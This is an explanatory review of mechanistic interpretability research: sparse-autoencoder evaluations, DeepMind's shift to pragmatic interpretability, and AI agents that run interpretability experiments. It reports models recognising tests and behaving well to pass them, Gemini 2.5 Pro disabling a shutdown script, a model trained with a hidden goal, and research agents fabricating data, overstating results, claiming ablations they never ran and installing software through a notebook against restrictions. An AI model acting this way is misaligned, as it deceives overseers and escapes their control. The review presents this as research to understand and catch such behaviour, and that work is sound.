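Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the work, say they kept finding promising results for SAEs that disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. A team that had stopped after the 19.6% result would have published a success. They say they "really wanted SAEs to win", but their final results were substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

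They also tested all eight SAE designs. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a year of better reconstruction scores had led to very little improvement, at least on this task.

These results don't rule out better SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which probes using all of an SAE's latents beat ordinary probes on safety-related data, though the ordinary probes were again given only a single token. The DeepMind team mentions another study in which SAEs did better at detecting personal information, except when all the text was in English.

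### Known features and random directions

Poor results on a task don't show whether an SAE has found the wrong features or whether the right features are unhelpful for that task. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the features directly, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. To match the data, they trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

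In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all very common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK, which differs only in how it limits the number of active latents, recovered 3.

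The reconstruction score didn't show how many features an SAE had recovered. A researcher who saw only the 0.71 couldn't have told the SAE that recovered 43% of the features from those that recovered 9% or less. This result is firmer than the 9% figure, which depends heavily on the experiment's design and shouldn't be read as the share of a real model's features that SAEs find. Real features don't occur independently of one another, whereas these did.

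On real language models, the team compared fully trained SAEs with baselines in which it restricted part of the SAE to random values. The baselines scored close to the trained SAEs on the accuracy of latent descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan (0.73 against 0.72).

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the baseline that generally did best wasn't very random. Each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction that meets this condition can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something perpendicular to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The smaller Gemma model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in such a large space almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a random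 direction. Every latent could therefore move a long way towards a real feature.

Baselines did worse on some tests when Korznikov and colleagues made them stricter by completely freezing the directions. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one design, and the editing score for another fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. On probing, though, a frozen SAE matched a trained one at some settings, possibly because one of its tens of thousands of latents will fit almost any concept by chance. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method, which seems about right.

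### What SAEs were good at finding

SAEs have a better record when researchers don't know what they are looking for. While preparing the test on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that differed most between the harmful and harmless examples. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions.

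The team fixed the data before the final comparison, which helped the dense probes as much as the SAE probes. The SAEs had therefore contributed to the result that made them look unnecessary. Without the fix, the dense probes would probably have learned the accidental pattern and done worse on unfamiliar data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label really were ungrammatical. The team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent did better than an ordinary probe. In another dataset, they used a latent to discover that AI-written text tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space.

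The team later showed that ordinary probes could expose both flaws. Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use for finding such flaws, because other people had already built websites for browsing latents. They also doubt that ordinary probes would always work, because a probe combines everything into one direction and might not reveal an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important.

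Researchers have also used SAEs to find features they weren't looking for. Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were using SAEs to study made-up answers when they found latents that were active on a name only if the model knew facts about it, and others that were active only if it didn't. Adding these latents to the model's activations could make it invent facts about unknown people, or say that it didn't know the answer to a simple question. This is good causal evidence, because the researchers hadn't selected the latents for their effect on the answers.

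Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. SAEs helped with this too. The DeepMind team thinks highly of the study but notes that the investigators had access to a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents. Some successful approaches amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not be possible with a real hidden goal.

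In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda concludes from this evidence that SAEs are "pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, but that simpler methods work better when a researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

### From SAEs to a new programme

Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone wouldn't have changed the team's direction. Other groups had also found SAEs worse than simpler methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge and for steering its behaviour. SAEs had beaten proper baselines mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they outperformed other methods shouldn't be so hard to find.

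The team therefore gave less priority to improving SAEs but kept them as a tool. It guessed that the field had put too much effort into them. It planned to study models trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models.

In December 2025 the team went further and said it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. It felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. It now thinks it would have progressed much faster by evaluating SAEs on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal researchers can't test yet.

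This is a judgement in hindsight, but the evidence supports most of it. A probing test needs only a trained SAE and some labelled data, so the team could have run one in 2024. It would probably have shown that better reconstruction wasn't leading to better probes. But the choice of task would have mattered a lot, because probing is one of the things SAEs do badly. A team that tested only probing might have dropped SAEs before anyone found out how useful they were for exploration.

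The team's favourite example of the alternative comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

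That method, a steering vector, needed one pair of prompts and almost no understanding of the model's circuits. SAEs did no better, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this purpose. The DeepMind team notes that the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour itself, and so might have caused some of what it seemed to reveal, but the team doesn't think this happened.

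Full reverse-engineering still looked very distant. Features overlap within and across layers, self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret, and SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Modern models also produce long chains of reasoning and use software tools, so studying a single pass through the network explains less of what they do. The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which explains its successes, and a long tail of messy heuristics, on which it has made little progress.

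### The argument for pragmatic interpretability

The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main purpose of the research is to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well.
2. The work should pay off within about ten years.
3. Researchers easily fool themselves about their progress, and objective tasks are the best protection.
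4. Tasks on today's models are reasonable stand-ins for problems with future models.
5. Partial understanding is often enough for such tasks.
6. Most people in the field already prefer research driven by curiosity, so an additional researcher would do more good by working on a task.

More interpretability researchers should therefore choose problems for their likely effect on AGI, measure progress on proxy tasks, and use whatever method works.

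The argument can still work if some of its premises are weakened. The team says it would work in much the same way with other long-term goals, and that frequent feedback would still be valuable if AGI were 20 years away. Someone who only wanted to understand neural networks could drop the first two premises and still accept that an explanation should make testable predictions.

The experience with sparse autoencoders is good evidence that researchers can fool themselves, since the field spent a year improving a metric that few people knew how to interpret. It is weaker evidence that proxy tasks are the best way to prevent this, because the metric was also a sort of proxy. The team accepts that proxy tasks can mislead too. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model when it writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss every careful lie.

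For the claim that partial understanding is enough, the team offers the Sonnet case and one of its own investigations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test where finishing one step would trigger a shutdown, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction came first. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Nobody had to look at an activation. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

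These examples show that the approach can work, but not how often, because the team chose them as illustrations and doesn't say how many similar projects failed.

The last premise may be the weakest. The team says it is "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people are working on ambitious reverse-engineering. Its impression is that most of the field favours curiosity, but favouring curiosity is different from working on ambitious reverse-engineering, and the team has no count of either group.

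### Can anyone judge early science by its payoff?

Bau (2025) answered in *In Defense of Curiosity* that questions about what thinking or meaning is deserve study even if the answers have no obvious use. His example was glass from Murano, near Venice, which glassmakers were using for spectacles in 1600. In 1609, Galileo used it to build a better telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal ships long before they were visible to the eye. He then pointed it at the sky and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks interpretability is at a similar point, because AI gives people a second example of intelligence, and one they can take apart.

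Galileo's story is one case of curiosity succeeding, and it doesn't show how many other curious people found nothing. A reader also objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moved. Bau agreed and revised the text to give Galileo an important question and an instrument that could help answer it, which is fairly close to what the DeepMind team asks of an exploratory project. Galileo also had drawings of the Moon within months.

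Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected more generally in a comment on the DeepMind post that nobody can identify the practical value of the most important discoveries beforehand. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Rohin Shah, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from smaller steps.

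Both could be right, because a few rare breakthroughs might account for much of the total value even if most progress is gradual. The DeepMind team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and wants part of the field to continue with it, but says its own members disagree about how much to do. So the two sides differ mainly on how much of the field's effort should be undirected, and neither has data that would settle the question.

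### Can tasks crowd out understanding?

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. Full understanding is more like using a proper debugger, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working, which matters if future AI is very different from today's.

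Gao disagrees that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanation and see whether the model still works. They can also apply causal scrubbing, the strict test on which the IOI circuit did badly. He says every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker tests and gradually make them harder.

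Gao's tests could become another internal score for everyone to improve, as happened in 2024, but they are much harder to pass by accident. An SAE could reconstruct activations well without anyone understanding its latents, while Gao's tests require a stated explanation to perform the same function as the thing it explains. Passing them still doesn't show that the explanation will be useful for anything.

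One commenter questioned whether Gao's goal makes sense. They argued that a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that even a reliable answer about one behaviour requires some assurance that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. If Gao would accept robust but incomplete explanations, the commenter wasn't sure how his programme differed from the pragmatic one. Another reader defended the distinction, arguing that many pragmatic methods look for a warning sign and then try to remove it, which may teach a model to hide the sign, while someone who understands the cause might be able to fix the cause instead.

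Focusing on tasks can also displace understanding for a practical reason. Training an SAE or tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, while writing a prompt takes minutes. If a team judges both on the same task, the prompt will often be the better choice, and the team will move on. That is the right decision if the task is what matters. But a field that always decides this way will end up with methods that do well on tasks, and it may learn about a model's internal workings only when doing so helps with a task.

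The DeepMind team replies that a task can itself test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving someone. This is a fair answer for questions about behaviour. It works less well for questions about mechanism, because the shutdown case shows that researchers can predict what a model will do without knowing how it works internally.

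Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic did some of the work that DeepMind admires most. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. The Sonnet project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't bring out the bad behaviour, so a score based on those mentions would have favoured the wrong vectors.

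Another project he supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's assistant persona, and only then applied it to tasks such as making the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to find. Most researchers have neither, so the team still advises them to set time limits.

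Researchers also disagree about which models to study. The DeepMind team prefers to explore real models and is wary of artificial ones built to show a particular fault. A commenter argued for using artificial models, because future models may differ from current ones in ways that researchers can imitate only by building those differences in. For example, forcing a current model to begin its answer with "My secret is" can make it reveal information, but a more capable model may recognise the trick, so a researcher who tested only current models could choose the wrong method. Nanda accepted that artificial models are useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would teach much about real ones.

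*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post responding to both Nanda and Gao, takes a middle position. It credits the pragmatic side with grounding its research in how models behave, but argues that both sides miss something.

### Where the groups went next

Google DeepMind's team kept working with SAEs. Later in December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its free collection of trained SAEs. In 2026 it was publishing informal updates as the Language Model Interpretability team. By then, Engels, who had co-led the SAE probing study, was working with the team. One of his 2026 posts is about understanding broadly how a model behaves in training, testing and real use, including unexpected behaviour. Researchers can do much of that without examining the model's internals, which fits the new programme.

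Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a similar retreat. In August 2025 it organised a meeting with Goodfire called "Interpretability: the next 5 years". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper written for the meeting, describes an awkward time when successes were increasing quickly but outsiders were often dismissive. Anthropic also seems to have supported both approaches. Gao counts Anthropic's attribution graphs as ambitious interpretability, while DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Sonnet as a model of pragmatic interpretability. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly how it divides its researchers between the two in late 2026.

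Some people had left earlier. Daniel Tan announced at the end of 2024 that he was moving from mechanistic to "prosaic" interpretability, which studies models mainly through their behaviour. Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, where part of the IOI work took place. He has written that he spends most of his time on "relatively cheap interventions" that AI companies could use to reduce risk on a small budget.

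## What changes when AI agents run the experiments?

An AI agent is a language model that can run tools, read the results and decide what to do next. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about his group's work, Chenhao Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for such agents. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by ablation. Agents might also take over explanation, where the Chinchilla project stalled. By 2026, several groups had built agents for this.

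### One agent's loop

Haklay and colleagues described one such agent in March 2026, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. A researcher gives it 20 prompts for a task and a list of components that earlier work had already placed in the circuit, so the agent only has to explain them. It studies one component at a time:

1. The agent starts with the component's attention patterns and "logit lens" results on ten prompts. The logit lens converts an intermediate activation into scores for possible next tokens, as if the model had stopped there.
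2. It reads the results and writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses its next experiments and gives a reason for each. It can patch activations, look at more attention patterns or use the logit lens again, and it can write new prompts.
4. Separate software runs the experiments and returns the results, and the agent goes back to step 2.
5. When the agent has no more experiments to request, it writes a short description of what the component does, with the main evidence.

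Claude then reads all the descriptions and groups the components that seem to do the same job, without running anything further.

Some of the experiments were sensible. For example, to test whether a head in the IOI circuit handles only people's names, the agent wrote a sentence in which a company sends a proposal to a client.

The team tested the agent on six published analyses. Two covered the IOI task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, another small model. The others covered choosing a later year, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour and keeping track of which object is in which box. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 for each component it analysed. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as judge, matching each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones.

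The agent's answers were fairly close to the published ones but rarely matched them completely. A much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of results for each component in a single prompt and asked for a description, and Claude couldn't request more results. So the agent either learned little from its follow-up experiments or learned things that the score doesn't measure. Haklay and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since the score compares only the final answers, not how the agent tested them.

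### Why agreement with published answers proves little

Claude may have already known some of the answers. Both Claude and GPT-5, the judge, could describe the IOI circuit from memory, and Claude listed the heads by number. This would have been hard to tell from the agent's logs, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own wording and still made mistakes.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

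result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the real results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. An agent reciting from memory would do equally well at both. Accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so the agent, Claude, was using its experimental results. But accuracy barely fell at lower noise levels, perhaps because Claude could still make out the real pattern, or because it filled the gaps from memory.

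Claude could also guess the algorithm. It showed no sign of having memorised the analysis of the box task, but it proposed a similar algorithm without running any experiments. Researchers have explained only a few behaviours in this much detail, and the same kinds of attention head appear in several of them, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

The published answers may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. The team checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. That is still a strong tendency, since the head can attend to many tokens, and it may behave more consistently on IOI sentences. The label is probably incomplete rather than baseless, but an agent would have lost marks for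 pointing this out.

### Swapping heads that should do the same job

The team therefore tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, the team swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend, and separately the weights that determine what they copy:

distance = (change from the first swap + change from the second swap) / 2

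Each change measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, and it is 0 if they stay the same. The team then calculated a standard measure of grouping called the silhouette score:

score for one head = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.25 = 0.2. A negative score means the head is closer on average to the heads in another group than to those in its own.

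| Average score | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored better than random ones on all five tasks, which independently supports the original findings. The agent's groups also beat random ones, but most scored near zero. Results varied a lot between runs, and the agent's best run on the acronym task scored 0.30, well above the published group's 0.16. A researcher could run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping.

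The test checks only the groups, so a correct group with a wrong description would still pass. It may also reject some correct groups. Two heads in different layers could do the same job on differently encoded inputs, and swapping them would then damage the model. The published groups for object colours scored only 0.02, and the test can't show whether the groups are wrong or the test is flawed.

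### Circuits with a known answer

Another way to keep an agent from recalling the answer is to use circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The circuits contain 163 components in total. They left out two IOI models because agents might remember the IOI circuit.

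The agent HyVE looks at a component's activations, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then gives the component one of five labels, describes it in words and says what task the whole circuit performs.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
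| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same label. An agent that always gave that label would score 44%.

The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that the three commercial models' hypotheses nearly always fit the agent's observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that worked, but its tests often didn't cover everything the hypothesis claimed.

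An agent can also get the right answer without doing any mechanistic interpretability. The team gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model (77%), but it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of them. In four others, it never loaded the transformer and worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues discovered this by reading what the agent had done, since its score didn't show how it reached its answers.

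Another test of HyVE used a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small artificial transformers, got one right and seven wrong. It often inferred causation from a correlation between a component's output and the answer. This is only one circuit, but the result suggests that scores on artificial transformers are a poor guide to which model to use on an ordinary language model.

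### Reading attribution graphs

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that fully annotating one attribution graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. They had GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model, describe each feature and then group the descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the intermediate step is Texas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, so the groups contributed to the model's answers.

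The team also compared its groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time with automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, 67% with the human groups and 22% with random groups. This test favours the automatic method because that method forms its groups from the same sort of descriptions that the test uses. A second test used passages of text instead, and the automatic and human groups both scored 82%. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found.

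Cheap annotation allows searches that nobody would do by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, which at 5 cents each would cost about $50, and had another model choose ten for people to read. Two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active while the model completed a sentence about a highway that never mentioned water, apparently because the model was about to name a fork of a river.

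This method is a fixed series of prompts rather than an agent, as is *ADAG* (2026), a similar pipeline that groups and describes neurons. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a system of agents that moves through a graph to answer questions in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on a spurious feature. The system was tested on three tasks: finding such features, getting fine-tuned models to reveal hidden knowledge, and bypassing a model's safeguards. On each, it did at least as well as methods designed for that task that didn't use the graph. This comparison is useful because SAEs had often lost to simpler baselines.

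### Labelling and finding SAE latents

When agents label SAE latents, much depends on how the labels are scored. In a 2025 training project, Parkhamchuk and Payne built a labeling agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared it with Delphi, a standard tool that has a language model label each latent in a single pass. The scores mostly measure how well another model can predict from the label where the latent will be active.

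On 27 latents, Delphi averaged 83.8%, the agent 81.6% and human interpretability researchers 67.6%. But the human descriptions seem to have scored lower because they were thorough. One latent was active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". A description that covered all three scored 59% on one test, while Delphi's, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5%.

The agent learned little from its extra freedom. In one run it tested four theories and then rephrased its answer 45 times to gain two percentage points. It could also steer the model to see how a latent affects the output, but it rarely did, because this didn't improve its scores. As the developers revised its instructions to raise the scores, its descriptions became more like Delphi's.

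Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, published in September, changed what the agent had to explain. Their agent, DAFI, says what activates a latent, what the latent makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For the first part, the score combines the share of prompts that should activate the latent and do (A) with the share that shouldn't and don't (B):

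input score = 2AB / (A + B)

A description can't score well just by covering everything. A vague one might get A = 0.9 and B = 0.5, for a score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. DAFI scored 91.4% on 100 latents, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. When describing effects on the output, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a simple method that doesn't revise its answers. DAFI uses these same scores to revise its descriptions, so some of its lead may come from being tuned to the metric. Still, two researchers who rated 40 of its explanations of the connection agreed with the automatic pass or fail at least 92% of the time.

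The best recent comparison of models, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked each to find the latent that best matched it among 131,072 in Gemma 2. The score averages three measures: how strongly the latent responds to the concept compared with the other latents, how well it separates the concept from similar text, and how well it steers the model towards the concept.

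| | Strength | Separation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents chosen by experts | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The first three agents are too close to rank, since their scores varied by up to about two points between runs. The gap in steering is partly due to the study's design. The agents could measure activations while they searched but had no tool for steering, and some of the expert latents came from a public list of latents chosen for steering.

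The mistakes in reading results are more worrying. In one search for a Portuguese latent, Opus 5 designed a good control by writing matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then ignored the result and chose a latent that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). It did better when looking for a latent for cats, where it thought to test "copycat killer" and so rejected a latent that only detected the letters "cat".

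### Daily use at Goodfire

Benchmarks set the research question in advance, unlike real projects. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes using agents for several months in the company's own research in 2025, when all its researchers and engineers used AI tools daily.

The company's main lesson was to let agents run code in a notebook, a document that holds code, results and comments and keeps its data in memory. An agent that writes ordinary scripts may spend minutes loading a model, hit a trivial error and have to start again. In a notebook, it can fix only the faulty step. Agents using scripts also tended to leave near-identical files with confusing names, while a dated notebook for each experiment gave people a record to check later. Notebooks also weakened security, since some agents that weren't allowed to install software found they could do so through the notebook.

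Goodfire found its agents too optimistic in three ways:

- They took shortcuts. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent the data and plot the trend it expected.
- They put a favourable spin on poor results, for example by calling a weak score "meaningful signal" or featuring the one input in a hundred that worked.
- They mistook bugs for discoveries, and accepted results such as 100% accuracy that an experienced researcher would have distrusted.

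Software developers can often catch such problems by running tests, but an experiment has no test suite to show that its conclusion is right. Goodfire had a second agent look for errors, sometimes while the first was still working. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire still said human checking was the main limit on how many experiments its agents could usefully run.

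Tan reached the same conclusion about 2025. In one project his group examined, an agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list it had been given. Other agents reported ablations that their code didn't contain. These examples come from one company and one group, and neither counted how often this happened.

### Which human tasks have shrunk, and which have grown

People now need to spend much less time coding standard experiments, drafting labels and grouping the nodes of a graph. Agents can also attempt whole projects. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from August with separate agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments, check results and decide what to revise. The team gave the system the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers themselves, and asked it to test them. Three human experts scored its work between 83% and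 92% on data, design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code.

In one of its own projects, the system found an attention head in Pythia-1B that matters for reporting what someone else believes. Ablating the head cut accuracy from 86% to 34% but hardly affected prediction of ordinary text. The team calls the result a theory of belief, but most of the evidence is about which heads matter and when they form during training. This localises the behaviour well but leaves much of it unexplained.

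People still choose the questions and decide what counts as success, and the Mechanist team recommends keeping it that way even though its system can run alone. People also have far more to check. In the audit by Bai and colleagues, human checking took about 2.2 hours per output. At that rate, an agent that finished ten projects a day would create 22 hours of checking a day. Goodfire points out that people can ignore unchecked experiments more safely than unchecked software because other work doesn't depend on them, but this is true only until someone builds on the result. Nobody seems to have measured whether agents reduce the total time from a question to a confirmed answer.

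Much of this evidence comes from outdated models. Goodfire's examples involve Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and Haklay and colleagues used Opus 4.1. The failure rate of GPT-5.4's code was probably among the first of these figures to become obsolete. Goodfire expected many of the bad habits to disappear as models improved, and it now sells a research agent called Silico, for $1,000 a month according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Even the agents in SAEScientist-Bench have stronger successors, so its scores are best read as a minimum for what agents could do by the end of 2026.

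Opus 5 still tended to misread controls, so that problem may take longer to go away. Better models won't fix the problems with scoring, and they could make one worse. A newer model's training data probably includes more of the published circuits and their corrections, so its agreement with the literature is even weaker evidence that its experiments found anything.

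## Which research habits go with findings that last?

Experienced researchers give fairly similar advice about how to do mechanistic interpretability, but the evidence for that advice varies a lot. Some habits are supported by experiments in which checking a result changed the conclusion. The only evidence for other habits is what a few people remember about their own projects. Nobody seems to have recorded which habits a large set of teams followed and then compared how well their findings held up.

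Even the experiments support only the claim that a check catches a particular error. Findings from teams that run the check probably last longer, but that is a guess.

| Habit | Error it guards against | Supporting case | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a narrow question | Results that answer no question | Wong explained one attention head after he stopped asking about the whole Othello board | Experience |
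| Keep several hypotheses alive | Settling on the first plausible explanation | Two teams explained the same kind of network differently, and both missed something | Experience |
| Predict before testing | Adjusting the explanation to fit the result | OpenAI's bracket circuit correctly predicted two mistakes | Single cases |
| Try simple baselines first | Crediting a complex method with what a simple one can do | A better baseline cut the win rate of SAE probes from 19.6% to 8.7% | Experiment |
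| Run random controls | Finding structure that training didn't create | Partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones | Experiment |
| Test on new inputs | Explanations that fit only the examples behind them | The share of Pythia weights with a working rule fell from 12.0% to 0.4% | Experiment |
| Vary the ablation method | Mistaking a property of the test for one of the circuit | The IOI circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100% | Experiment |
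| Limit exploration time | Months spent on a dead end | The athlete project took six or seven person-months | Experience |
| Publish code and failures | Hidden errors and repeated work | Rerunning one project's code exposed an undisclosed limit of 20 examples | An audit of 30 projects |

### Questions, hypotheses and predictions

Nanda tells beginners to choose a well-defined problem, but he also thinks it is normal to start exploring with only a vague question. These views are compatible if exploration is supposed to produce a narrow question. Wong's project is a decent example, though he narrowed his question and set a deadline at the same time, so we can't tell which helped.

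In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda says a researcher who can think of four hypotheses in five minutes is in a much stronger position than one who can't think of any. He wants researchers to have at least two in mind and to expect both to be wrong. Wrong hypotheses are still useful because it is hard to notice a surprise without an expectation.

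Considering a second hypothesis makes researchers less attached to their first, but it doesn't ensure that they think of the right one. When two teams disagreed about how networks combine the elements of a mathematical group, a third team found small sets of vectors in the weights that neither had noticed. A second hypothesis might have made either team less confident, but they would still have missed the right answer unless they had happened to think of it.

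Researchers can use predictions to choose between the hypotheses they have thought of. According to *How I Think About My Research Process*, a great experiment distinguishes between several plausible hypotheses and tests a nontrivial prediction. Nanda tries to find such experiments by assuming a hypothesis is true, working out what else would have to be true, and looking for an implication he can test.

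Researchers should write down the size of the effect they expect as well as its direction. The IOI team correctly predicted that repeating the right name would cause more errors, but its algorithm implied far more errors than the model made.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the prediction shouldn't be only about interpretability concepts. Finding an SAE latent that has a causal effect and whose top examples look like a model noticing a test would be weak evidence. It would be better evidence if steering with a vector made from prompts about tests changed how often the model tried blackmail. That result is about behaviour, so someone who doesn't trust SAEs can still check it.

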